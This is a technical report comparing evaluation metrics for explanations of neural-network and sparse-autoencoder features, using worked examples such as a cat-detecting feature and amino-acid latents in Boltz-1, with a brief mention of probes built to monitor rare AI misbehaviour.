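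On the benchmark, LINE's average AUC across 100 neurons in each of six trained networks was 0.95, against 0.84 for the best competitor, and its mean activation difference was 3.71, against 2.74. The AUC comparison is more reliable because the activation differences are averaged over networks whose scales differ. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that neither metric passes all of the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues, and that CoSy may favour more specific concepts.

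For that reason they added a test without generated images. They correlated each neuron's activations over a whole validation set with the similarity a vision-language model computes between each image and the neuron's label. LINE again came first overall, with an average correlation of 0.047. Describe-and-Dissect, which had the lowest AUC on the benchmark, came second with 0.041.

On the two networks trained to recognise scenes, the order flipped. For the larger network, LINE led Describe-and-Dissect on AUC, 0.94 against 0.84, but trailed it on correlation, 0.036 against 0.057. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the labels from Describe-and-Dissect as overly broad, giving "various perched creatures" as an example. A metric that penalises overly broad labels but not overly narrow ones would produce this kind of reversal. However, all of these correlations are low, and other differences between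 the methods could also explain the reversal. The overall result supports the claim that LINE's advantage is more than an artefact of the benchmark, but it doesn't settle how large that advantage is.

### Scores that do not move with the base rate

The best argument for these metrics is that their values do not depend on how common positives are in the test data. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, examined common metrics against five desirable properties. Macro recall, the average recall across classes, has all five, and it is the same as balanced accuracy when there are two classes.

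One of the five is invariance to prevalence. In an example from Opitz, a classifier recognises 15 of the 25 items in one class and 10 of the 15 in the other, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.63. Doubling the second class, with the same proportion of errors, leaves the score at 0.63 but raises the precision for that class from 0.50 to 0.67, although the classifier is no better. Opitz reads macro recall as the accuracy the classifier would have if all classes were equally common. With two classes, guessing without looking at the input scores 0.5 at any prevalence.

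Balanced accuracy and AUC group inputs by whether the feature fires, so they do not change with the firing rate. Inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC and the undivided mean activation difference group inputs by whether the concept is present, so they do not change with the concept rate. This helps when comparing results from datasets with different proportions of positives.

But a score that is unaffected by the base rate can't show how precision falls as positives become rarer. Cao, Chicco and Hoffman (2020), in *The MCC-F1 curve*, give an example with 10 true positives, no false negatives, 60 true negatives and 30 false positives. Balanced accuracy is 0.83, while precision is 0.25. Positives make up a tenth of that dataset. If they were rarer and the error rates stayed the same, balanced accuracy would still be 0.83, but precision would fall to 0.03 when 1% of examples are positive and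 0.003 when 0.1% are.

Opitz's reading and the objection from Cao and colleagues are both correct, but they address different questions. Balanced accuracy measures performance as if the feature fired on half of all inputs. On ordinary inputs, where the feature fires on perhaps one in a thousand, false positives can outnumber true positives while balanced accuracy is still high. Scores that split inputs by whether the concept is present can hide low recall rather than low precision.

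The same issue limits what experiments on imbalanced data can show. Kantamneni and colleagues used AUC to test whether classifiers built on sparse autoencoder latents beat simpler probes on 113 datasets. In one experiment, they varied the proportion of positives in both training and test data, using 19 values from 5% to 95%, and found no meaningful advantage for the latents at any of them.

A floor of 5% is far above the rates of many concepts that latents supposedly represent, and AUC does not show what happens below it. A latent that fires with equal strength on every input with the concept and on 1% of all other inputs has an AUC of 0.995 at any concept rate. But the share of its firings that are on the concept drops from 84% when 5% of inputs contain the concept to 9% when 0.1% do, and at that lower rate the concept is a poor explanation of the latent.

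Testing at that rate would have been difficult because their test sets averaged 1,945 examples, which at 0.1% would contain about two positives.

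## Precision, recall and the measures that combine them

Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC give credit for true negatives, which make up nearly the whole test set when a feature rarely fires. Precision and recall leave true negatives out. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), uses only the inputs on which the feature fires, and precision, TP / (TP + FP), uses only the inputs that contain the concept.

In the toy example, the pet feature fires on three of six animal pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues score four explanations of this feature, and the scores show how precision and recall behave.

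| Explanation | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 |
| "pet" (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose someone adds 994 landscapes without animals, and the feature doesn't activate on any of them. The explanation "animal" is as wrong as before, but its accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.997, while its precision stays at 0.5.

But recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score as "pet". A larger test set would not help, because the formula for recall leaves out false positives and the formula for precision leaves out false negatives. Making an explanation broader can therefore never lower its recall. For the cat feature, which fires on 1,000 of a million photographs, "photograph" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.001. A description that fits just one of the cat pictures has a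 precision of 1 and a recall of 0.001.

Removing or adding a given share of the labels has the same effect on precision and recall at every firing rate. Removing half of the labels from an exact explanation lowers recall to 0.5 and leaves precision at 1, whether the feature fires on half of all inputs or on one in 10,000. Doubling the labels lowers precision to 0.5 and leaves recall at 1.

### Rating the strongest inputs

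Measuring recall takes few concept labels because only the inputs where the feature fires need them. For the cat feature, that means at most 1,000 labels instead of a million. A researcher can show people some of the inputs that activate a feature most and ask whether the explanation fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the share that fit is recall. Most human studies of explanations have measured this or something close to it, and Oikarinen and colleagues knew of none that had used a metric sensitive to both kinds of error. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) then designed a study that estimates how well an explanation fits activations across all inputs.

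Measuring precision requires inputs that contain the concept, which are hard to find when the concept is rare. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a cat, raters must look through about 100,000 random photographs to find 100 that show one. Generating pictures of cats avoids this search.

Rating an explanation on only the feature's strongest inputs can mislead even as a measure of recall. If, as before, the cat feature responds more strongly to black cats than to other cats, its top ten photographs all show black cats. The explanation "black cat" then gets a perfect rating, although its recall over all 1,000 firings is only 0.5.

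Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found an early case of the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took one neuron in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, and read the sentences that activated it most in three collections of text. In questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had used only one collection would have reached a clear but wrong explanation of the neuron.

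To see how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from the top of a neuron's ranking, against 14% of random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The researchers also picked random directions in the network's activation space, and the top sentences for these directions showed a pattern 82% of the time, about as often as those for real neurons. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains sentences that resemble one another. A shared pattern among the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

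Oikarinen and colleagues correctly blame the illusion partly on the use of top inputs alone, which amounts to measuring only recall. But recall could have shown that the song explanation was too narrow, because its recall on the Wikipedia sentences would have been close to zero. Recall cannot detect that an explanation is too broad.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" gets a high score under the automated method that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, because that score depends disproportionately on recall. Every firing is on the word "stop", but the score mostly leaves out all the other uses of the word, where the feature does not fire.

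Gao and colleagues warn that this failure becomes more severe as autoencoders grow and their features become rarer and more specific. As a hypothetical example, if one "stop" in 20 follows "don't" or "can't", the explanation "stop" has a precision of 0.05. If a larger autoencoder splits the feature into two equally common ones, one for each phrase, the explanation's precision falls to 0.025 for each, while its recall stays at 1.

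There is some evidence that real features behave this way. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts with the same properties as the texts that activate a feature, and checked whether the feature fired on them. They call the share of new texts on which it fires the feature's sensitivity. This measure doesn't use a verbal explanation, but it corresponds most closely to what this report calls precision, because it tests how often the feature fires on suitable inputs. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to fire, even though human raters confirmed that the new texts resembled the originals. Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders became wider, in all seven types they tested.

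Gao and colleagues wanted to measure precision too, but found it extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the judge, so they used explanations made of short word patterns with wildcards instead. A program takes up to 16 texts that activate the feature, finds the shortest ending of each that still activates it, and tests which words in that ending a filler can replace. A computer can then match the resulting patterns against any amount of text. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another's had 0.06 and 0.05. The patterns cannot express most of what an English sentence can, so a low score may reflect this limitation as much as the difficulty of explaining the feature.

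### How precision depends on the firing rate

Precision contains no true negatives, but that does not make it independent of rarity. Write R for recall and F for the false positive rate, which is the share of silent inputs that contain the concept. Of n inputs, the feature fires on πn, and πRn of these contain the concept. It is silent on (1 − π)n, and (1 − π)Fn of these contain the concept. Precision is therefore

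precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive the same formula from Bayes' theorem and stress that precision changes with the share of positives, while recall and the false positive rate do not. The second column of figures below uses their example of a classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

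| Firing rate π | Precision if R = 1 and F = 1% | Precision if R = 0.6 and F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 0.917 | 0.985 |
| 1% | 0.503 | 0.858 |
| 0.1% | 0.091 | 0.375 |
| 0.01% | 0.010 | 0.057 |

This is consistent with the finding that doubling the labels halves precision at every firing rate. Doubling adds one false positive per true positive however rare the feature is, whereas a fixed false positive rate produces more false positives per true positive as the feature becomes rarer. Precision reaches one half only if the false positive rate F is at most πR / (1 − π), which for a rare feature is roughly the firing rate times recall. To reach that precision for a feature that fires on one input in 1,000, an explanation can therefore be wrong on at most about one silent input in 1,000.

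This arithmetic matters for recall at a fixed false positive rate, a score that researchers often use for probes. They set the threshold so that the probe flags, say, 1% of the inputs without the concept, and report the share of inputs with the concept that it flags. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, use this score alongside AUC. They want to prepare for monitoring AI systems that misbehave so rarely that developers have thousands of ordinary examples and perhaps one to ten bad ones. They use spam emails and dishonest answers as stand-ins for misbehaviour, and test every probe on a set that is half positive and half negative.

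Here the concept is the truth and the alarm is the prediction, so precision and recall swap. The concept rate q replaces π in the formula, which then gives the share of alarms that are right. This report calls that share recall. If one input in 1,000 is bad and the false positive rate is 1%, at most about 9% of alarms are right, even for a probe that catches every bad input. On the half-and-half test set, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be right.

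Tyagi and Heimersheim report AUC and recall at a 1% false positive rate. Neither depends on the concept rate, so the half-and-half set does not distort them. Recall at a 1% false positive rate is the more demanding score, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including useless ones. But when the concept is rare, a gain in this recall can add little to precision, the share of alarms that are correct. With one to ten positive examples, training on many negatives instead of an equal number raised recall by 0.093 on average for the five best probes on the email data. If that took a probe from 0.5 to 0.593, precision at a concept rate of 0.1% would rise from 4.8% to 5.6%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while still catching half of the bad inputs would raise precision to 33%.

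Someone who reviews every alarm by hand may accept ten false alarms for each real one if the misbehaviour is serious enough. But at that ratio the concept covers only about 9% of the probe's firings, so it is a poor explanation of what makes the probe fire.

### Amino acids and a change of threshold

Jedryszek and Crook (2026) give a recent example from biology that needs both scores in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts protein structure, and one input is a residue, a single amino acid in a protein chain. They ran a sparse autoencoder on 196,175 residues and compared each latent's firing with the amino acid on which it fired most often.

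They define precision as the share of a latent's firing that occurs on that amino acid, and recall as the share of that amino acid's residues on which the latent fires. They note that the two terms swap if one treats "fires on glutamine" as an explanation to test. The table uses the swapped definitions.

| Latent and explanation | Counts as firing above | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 484, "glutamine" | 0.6 of its maximum | 0.65 | 0.008 |
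| 484, "glutamine" | 0.15 of its maximum | 0.08 | about 0.5 |
| 1242, "leucine" | 0.6 of its maximum | 1.00 | 0.027 |
| 1242, "leucine" | 0.15 of its maximum | 0.67 | about 0.5 |
| 1652, "tryptophan" | 0.6 of its maximum | 1.00 | 0.977 |

The tryptophan latent is ideal because it fires on nearly every tryptophan and on nothing else. At the high threshold, the glutamine and leucine latents each look like a detector for their amino acid that misses nearly every occurrence of it.

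At a lower threshold, each latent fires on half of the residues of its type, so recall alone would rate the two explanations as equally good. But their precision differs, because 67% of the leucine latent's firing is on leucine, while only 8% of the glutamine latent's firing is on glutamine. Glutamine makes up about 4% of the residues, so the glutamine latent must be active on roughly a quarter of the collection at that threshold. The explanation "glutamine" is therefore informative about the latent's strongest responses but almost uninformative about its weak ones.

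Jedryszek and Crook also show that the problem with top inputs affects newer tests too. They gave a language model four stretches of protein on which a latent fires, plus one intruder, and asked it to find the intruder. Seventeen of 141 latents passed. Ten of the 17 fired on at most 18% of the occurrences of their amino acid, even with the usual firing threshold halved. The task doesn't check whether a latent is silent on other residues of the same type, so a latent can pass even when its obvious label has very low precision.

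### F1 and IoU

Since each score misses one kind of error, the natural step is to combine them. The ordinary average won't do. "Photograph" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.001 for the cat feature, which average to 0.5. F1 uses the harmonic mean instead, which stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

"Photograph" has an F1 of 0.002. Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the inputs where the feature fires and the concept is present by the inputs where at least one of these holds:

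IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

Intersection over union became a common score for vision models after Bau and colleagues used it in 2017 to compare the pixels where a feature is active with the pixels people had labelled with a concept.

| Explanation | Illustration | Recall | Precision | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "cat" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Too narrow | "black cat" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
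| Too broad | "cat or rabbit" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated | "teapot" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | "cat playing a violin" | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

These differences are large and do not shrink with the firing rate. Halving or doubling the number of positive labels from an exact explanation gives an F1 of 0.67 and an IoU of 0.5 at any firing rate. For the pet feature, IoU is 0.67 for "dog", 0.33 for "cat", 0.5 for "animal" and 1 only for "pet".

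F1 and IoU always put explanations in the same order, because one is a function of the other. Let S = TP + FP + FN, so that IoU = TP / S. Then 1 + IoU = (S + TP) / S = (2TP + FP + FN) / S, and

F1 can be calculated directly from intersection over union (IoU). Let TP, FP and FN be the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and let S = TP + FP + FN, so that IoU = TP / S. Then 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) = (2TP / S) × S / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = F1.

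F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so the two metrics rank explanations of a single feature in the same order. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the choice between them does not matter for comparisons, but the rankings can differ when scores are averaged over many features, because F1 is higher than IoU for middling explanations. Suppose one labelling method explains one feature perfectly and another not at all, while a second method has an IoU of 0.45 on both. The first method has the higher mean IoU (0.5 against 0.45), and the second has the higher mean F1 (0.62 against 0.5).

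In the Boltz-1 results, F1 favours a specific description of latent 1817 over a broad one with higher recall. The latent fires on fewer than 20 of the 196,175 residues, all of them histidines. The description "histidine" therefore has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.003 and its F1 is about 0.006. A language model wrote a more specific description, which named the histidine in HRD, a three-residue motif that occurs in a family of enzymes called kinases. The latent fired on nine of the 23 such histidines, and these made up 53% of its firing. This description has a recall of 0.53, a precision of 0.39 and an F1 of 0.45.

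A single score may not show what kind of error an explanation makes. "Black cat" and "cat or rabbit" have the same F1, and an F1 of 0.81 can come from perfect recall with a precision of 0.68 or from the reverse. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent with that score as a detector of words beginning with "S". It fires on many such words but not on "short", which has its own latent. That second latent also encodes that the word begins with "S", so leaving the first one inactive reduces the number of active latents without losing that information. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested.

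They treat the concept as the ground truth, so a missed "short" lowers what they call recall and what this report calls precision. In this report's terms, autoencoders with few active latents per token tended to have first-letter latents with high recall and low precision, while those with many active latents tended to have low recall and high precision. F1 was highest in between, but F1 alone doesn't show that the two extremes fail in opposite ways.

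F1 also depends partly on the base rate. An explanation that predicts firing on every input has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). That is 0.002 for the cat feature but 0.67 for a feature that fires on half of all inputs, the same score that "black cat" gets for the cat feature. Gao and colleagues encountered this problem in autoencoders whose latents fire very often, where token patterns explain the latents trivially. F1 and IoU work best for rare features and need to be reported with a baseline for common ones.

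Brabec and colleagues show that a change in the base rate can reverse a ranking by F1. For example, one explanation might have a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.01%, and another a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1%. When the feature fires on 10% of inputs, the second is better, with an F1 of 0.90 against 0.75. When it fires on 0.1%, the first is better, with an F1 of 0.71 against 0.15. Both rankings are correct for their data, so a published F1 means little unless the firing rate is reported with it.

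Both scores also need yes-or-no concept labels, and the threshold used to convert graded labels can decide the result. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on detecting rare classes, uses fraud data in which 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, and it counts the top 0.17% of scores as positive. The number of predicted positives then equals the number of real positives, so there are as many false positives as false negatives, and precision, recall and F1 are all the same.

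### AUPRC

The area under the precision-recall curve, AUPRC, does away with the threshold. It needs a graded concept score for each input, such as a model's probability that a photograph shows a cat. The calculation starts with the highest score and works down:

- At each distinct score, count every input with that score or a higher one as containing the concept, and compute precision and recall.
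- Multiply the precision by the amount that recall has risen since the previous step.
- Add up the products.

The result is precision averaged over the inputs on which the feature fires. It is 1 if every input on which the feature fires has a higher concept score than every input on which it doesn't.

Random concept scores give an AUPRC of about π, the fraction of inputs on which the feature fires. The inputs above any threshold are then a random sample, so precision is about π at every step. AUPRC weights each precision by the rise in recall at that step, and these rises add up to 1, so the total is also about π. The chance level of AUC is 0.5 for every feature, but that of AUPRC is 0.001 for the cat feature and 0.4 for a feature that fires on 40% of inputs. An AUPRC of 0.3 is therefore excellent evidence of a connection for the cat feature but worse than chance for the other.

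With labels of only zeros and ones there are just two steps. The first reaches recall R at precision P, and the second takes in everything else at precision π, so

AUPRC = PR + (1 − R)π.

This gives 1 for "cat", 0.5005 for "black cat", 0.5 for "cat or rabbit", and 0.001 for both "teapot" and the empty explanation. The scores resemble those from IoU and separate the explanations just as well.

With graded labels, AUPRC also depends on how the labels rank the inputs. The labelling model in the earlier example, where AUC was 0.999, scores all 1,000 rabbits slightly above all 1,000 cats. Precision at the k-th cat is therefore k / (1,000 + k), and averaging this over all the cats gives an AUPRC of about 0.31. If the model had ranked the cats first, AUPRC would be 1.

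As with AUC, swapping the roles of the two lists gives a different score. Inverse AUPRC ranks the inputs by activation and measures how well that ranking picks out those with the concept. Its chance level is the concept rate q.

### Whether AUPRC is better than AUC

Many researchers consider it settled that AUPRC is better than AUC when positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, that even many false positives barely lower AUC when negatives are abundant. *VAE-Inf* cites Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) for a similar point, that a large improvement on the rare class may barely change AUC. Brabec and colleagues add that AUC can depend mostly on parts of the curve that don't matter in practice, such as thresholds at which false alarms are very frequent.

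McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. They first write the two metrics in a form that makes them easy to compare. Let t be the concept score of a randomly chosen firing input, F(t) the share of silent inputs with a higher score, and q(t) the share of all inputs with a higher score. Then, with E for the average over firing inputs,

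AUC = 1 − E[F(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[F(t) / q(t)].

The second line follows because precision at threshold t is 1 − (1 − π)F(t) / q(t). Apart from the constant factor 1 − π, AUPRC differs from AUC only in the division by q(t). Since q(t) is tiny near the top of the ranking, AUPRC gives false positives there much more weight than those further down, while AUC weights all false positives equally.

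McDermott and colleagues then consider the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, swapping two neighbours when a silent input is just above a firing one. Each such swap raises AUC by the same amount wherever it occurs, but raises AUPRC more the higher in the ranking it occurs. For the cat feature, moving a cat from second place to first, past a rabbit, raises the precision at that cat from 0.5 to 1. If the 1,000th cat is in 2,000th place, moving it up by one raises its precision from 0.5 to 0.50025. The first swap therefore raises AUPRC about 2,000 times as much as the second.

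They argue that the choice between AUC and AUPRC should therefore depend on which errors matter, not on how rare the positives are. If nobody knows how people will use a model, there is no reason to prioritize correcting one error over another, and AUC is the fair choice. They also recommend AUC when missed cases do serious harm, as in cancer screening, because the cases that a doctor would miss are far down the ranking. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are a serious problem and people will look only at the top of the list, as in searching documents or choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests.

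Their second objection is about fairness. If positives are much more common in one group than in another, the correction that raises AUPRC most tends to be within the first group. Their proof assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate for the group with fewer positives. In a simulation with positive rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly chose the best of 15 random reorderings. Choosing by AUPRC worsened the ranking within the 1% group, while choosing by AUC improved the ranking within both groups. On four real datasets, the effect was mild and mixed where the groups had similar positive rates, and grew as the rates diverged.

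The same bias could affect explanations of features. If a feature fires often in English text and seldom in Serbian, choosing the explanation with the highest AUPRC may favor one that fits the English text well and the Serbian text poorly. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the possibility is a reason to score such groups separately.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and 135 cited only papers that do not make it. The most frequently cited source argues that precision-recall *curves* can be more informative under imbalance, which is different from preferring the area under them as a single score.

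Others have defended AUC on similar lines. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects the claim that AUC overestimates performance on rare conditions, arguing that AUPRC is lower because it measures something else. It adds that both metrics are limited because they depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 changes neither metric but would make the predictions useless to a doctor. *AUC is not the problem*, a reply to critics of the metric, argues that many of their complaints would apply to any metric used alone.

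The defenders of AUC are right that a high value is not in itself an error. "Cat" scores 1 and "cat or rabbit" scores 0.9995, which is the correct order. Problems arise when two explanations have different kinds of error, because their ranking then depends on how much each kind lowers the score. With yes-or-no labels, a false negative lowers AUC by 1 / (2πn) and a false positive lowers it by 1 / (2(1 − π)n). For the cat feature, missing one cat lowers AUC as much as wrongly including 999 rabbits. Near an exact explanation, one missed cat lowers F1 and AUPRC about as much as one added rabbit does.

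An explanation that misses ten of the 1,000 cats and includes nothing else scores lower than "cat or rabbit" on AUC (0.995 against 0.9995), but higher on AUPRC (0.99 against 0.5) and F1 (0.995 against 0.67). A cancer screening programme might well accept 999 false alarms to avoid one missed tumour, but it is hard to see why someone who wants to know what makes a feature fire would accept 999 wrong predictions for one more correct one. By McDermott and colleagues' own test, which is how much harm the errors do, AUPRC is better than AUC for this purpose.

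## Correlation and cosine similarity

Unlike precision, recall, F1, IoU and AUPRC, Pearson's correlation coefficient doesn't require a cutoff for when the feature fires, because it is computed from the raw activations. The concept labels can also be graded rather than binary, as in the automated method of Bills and colleagues.

Write aᵢ for the activation on input i, cᵢ for its concept label, μ for the mean of a list and σ for its standard deviation. The correlation is

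r = (1/n) Σ [(aᵢ − μ(a)) / σ(a)] × [(cᵢ − μ(c)) / σ(c)].

Each bracket measures how far an input's value is from the average of its list, in standard deviations. An input raises r if its two values are on the same side of their lists' averages and lowers r if they are on opposite sides. r ranges from −1 to 1 and is about 0 for unrelated lists.

For the cat feature and the explanation "cat", both lists have a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 0.0316. Each cat lies 31.6 standard deviations above the mean in both lists and adds 999 to the sum, while every other photograph lies 0.0316 below and adds 0.001. The 1,000 cats therefore supply 0.999 of the final score of 1 and the 999,000 true negatives supply 0.001, whereas in accuracy the cats supply 0.001 and the true negatives 0.999.

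### Yes-or-no lists

When both lists hold only zeros and ones, Pearson's formula reduces to

φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Statisticians call this the phi coefficient, and machine learning researchers call it the Matthews correlation coefficient.

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula that makes the effect of rarity easier to see. Let P be precision, R recall, S the share of silent inputs that lack the concept, and N the share of inputs without the concept on which the feature is silent. Then

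φ = √(P × R × S × N) − √[(1 − P)(1 − R)(1 − S)(1 − N)].

If the feature and the concept are both rare, S and N are close to 1. The second term is then close to 0, and the first is close to √(P × R). For "cat or rabbit", P is 0.5, R is 1, S is 0.999 and N is 1, so φ is √0.4995, or about 0.707.

Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves the limit by dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by TN and letting TN grow. Every term that still contains TN tends to a constant, which leaves TP / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)], the geometric mean of precision and recall. Crall was thinking of object detection, where a program draws boxes around objects and the number of boxes it correctly leaves out is practically unlimited. Ecologists, who measure how often two species share a site, had noticed the same limit earlier. They don't want a comparison of meadow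 flowers to change because someone added swamps and cities to the survey.

| Explanation | Illustration | √(precision × recall) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "cat" | 1 | 1 |
| Too narrow | "black cat" | 0.7071 | 0.7069 |
| Too broad | "cat or rabbit" | 0.7071 | 0.7068 |
| Unrelated | "teapot" | 0 | −0.0010 |
| Empty | "cat playing a violin" | undefined | undefined |

Correlation is undefined for the empty explanation, whose predictions are all zero, and for "photograph", which fits every input, because constant predictions have a standard deviation of zero. Evaluators usually set the score to 0 in such cases, which seems right because a constant prediction gives no information about when the feature fires.

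Adding true negatives still raises the correlation, but only up to a limit. In the toy example with six animal pictures, the explanation "dog" for the pet feature has a correlation of 0.71. Adding 994 landscapes raises this to 0.816, and adding more could never raise it above √(2/3), or 0.8165.

Suppose a feature fires at rate π and an explanation labels exactly the inputs on which it fires as positive. Removing half of these positive labels lowers the correlation from 1 to √[(1 − π) / (2 − π)]. Doubling the number of positive labels by adding false positives lowers it from 1 to √[(1 − 2π) / (2 − 2π)].

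| Firing rate π | Correlation with half of the labels | Correlation with twice the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.577 | undefined |
| 10% | 0.688 | 0.667 |
| 1% | 0.705 | 0.704 |
| 0.1% | 0.707 | 0.707 |

Both values tend to 1/√2 as the feature gets rarer, so each error lowers the score by at least 0.29. The simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues match these formulas down to a firing rate of 0.01%.

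Correlation is more lenient than F1 towards explanations whose precision and recall differ widely, because the geometric mean of two unequal numbers is further from the lower one than the harmonic mean is. Suppose one explanation of the cat feature fits 300 of the 1,000 cats and 700 other photographs, and another fits all 1,000 cats and 7,333 other photographs. The first scores higher on F1, by 0.30 to 0.21, but the second scores higher on correlation, by 0.35 to 0.30. Neither order is wrong, but correlation is less suitable for anyone who wants very broad explanations to be penalised heavily.

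Opitz collected the reasons that papers give for their choice of metric, and one paper chose Matthews correlation for "balanced measurement when the classes are of very different sizes". The measurement is balanced in the sense that both kinds of error always affect the score, but the score still depends on the class sizes. An explanation with perfect recall that also fits 1% of the inputs where the feature doesn't fire has a correlation of 0.99 if the feature fires on half of all inputs, 0.71 if it fires on 1% and 0.30 if it fires on 0.1%. The correlation drops because the explanation's precision falls as the feature becomes rarer.

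### From mean activation difference to correlation

When labels are yes-or-no and activations are graded, correlation is a rescaled version of the mean activation difference, D = m₁ − m₀. Here m₁ is the average activation on inputs with the concept, and m₀ is the average on inputs without it. Let q be the fraction of inputs that contain the concept.

- The average activation over all inputs is qm₁ + (1 − q)m₀.
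- The average of activation times label is qm₁, because the label is 0 wherever the concept is absent.
- The covariance, which is the second quantity minus q times the first, is qm₁ − q[qm₁ + (1 − q)m₀] = q(1 − q)D.
- The standard deviation of the labels is √(q(1 − q)).

Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations, and writing σ for that of the activations, gives

r = D × √(q(1 − q)) / σ.

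All explanations of one feature share the same σ, so correlation ranks them by D√(q(1 − q)), which is about D√q for rare concepts. The factor √q corrects the main fault of the mean activation difference, which is that it fails to detect explanations that are too narrow. "Black cat" has a nearly perfect D of 0.9995, but it covers half as many photographs as "cat", so its √q is 0.71 times that of "cat".

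The correction also works when the feature fires more strongly on some inputs than on others. In the earlier variant where black cats activate the feature at 5 and other cats at 3, the mean activation difference was higher for "black cat" than for "cat". Correlation is higher for "cat", at 0.97 compared with 0.86 for "black cat".

However, if black cats activated the feature more than about 2.4 times as strongly as other cats, "black cat" would have the higher correlation, even though it still misses half of the firings. This is because strong activations account for most of the variation in the list, and correlation measures how well an explanation predicts that variation. A researcher who cares only about whether the feature fires should binarise the activations first.

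### Background noise

The formula contains √q, which suggests that correlation must fall as the concept becomes rarer. Whether it does depends on σ.

Suppose the feature has a fixed activation h on inputs with the concept and zero activation elsewhere. Then D = h and σ = h√(q(1 − q)), so r = 1 however rare the concept is. Rarity reduces the factor √(q(1 − q)) in the correlation, but it reduces σ by the same proportion. Sparse autoencoder latents come close to this case because the autoencoder sets small values to zero.

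An ordinary neuron usually has some activation on every input. Suppose its activations vary with a standard deviation s both among inputs with the concept and among inputs without it, and write d = D/s for the gap between the two averages in units of that noise. The total variance is then σ² = s² + q(1 − q)D². Substituting this into the formula for r gives

r = d / √(d² + 1/(q(1 − q))).

For a rare concept, 1/(q(1 − q)) is much larger than d², so r is roughly d√q. The table uses a gap of three standard deviations, and the last column assumes normally distributed noise.

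| Concept rate q | r if the feature is silent elsewhere | r with noise, d = 3 | Inverse AUC with noise, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

The feature responds to the concept equally strongly in every row, but the concept accounts for a different share of the feature's total variation. That share, r², drops from 69% in the first row to less than 1% in the fourth, because almost all of the variation there comes from noise on inputs unrelated to the concept.

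An explanation with a correlation of 0.09 is worth keeping here, though most readers would discard it. If an evaluator counts the highest 0.1% of activations as firing and the noise is normally distributed, about 40% of those inputs contain a concept that occurs in one input in 1,000, and the phi coefficient between firing and the concept is about 0.40. Although binarising usually loses information, most of what it removes here is noise that no explanation of the feature should have to predict.

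Explanations for a single noisy feature keep the same order when the concept is rare. At a concept rate of 0.1%, an exact explanation has a correlation of 0.094, and one with half or twice as many labels has a correlation of about 0.067. The ratio between the scores is still 0.71, but the gap has shrunk from 0.29 to less than 0.03.

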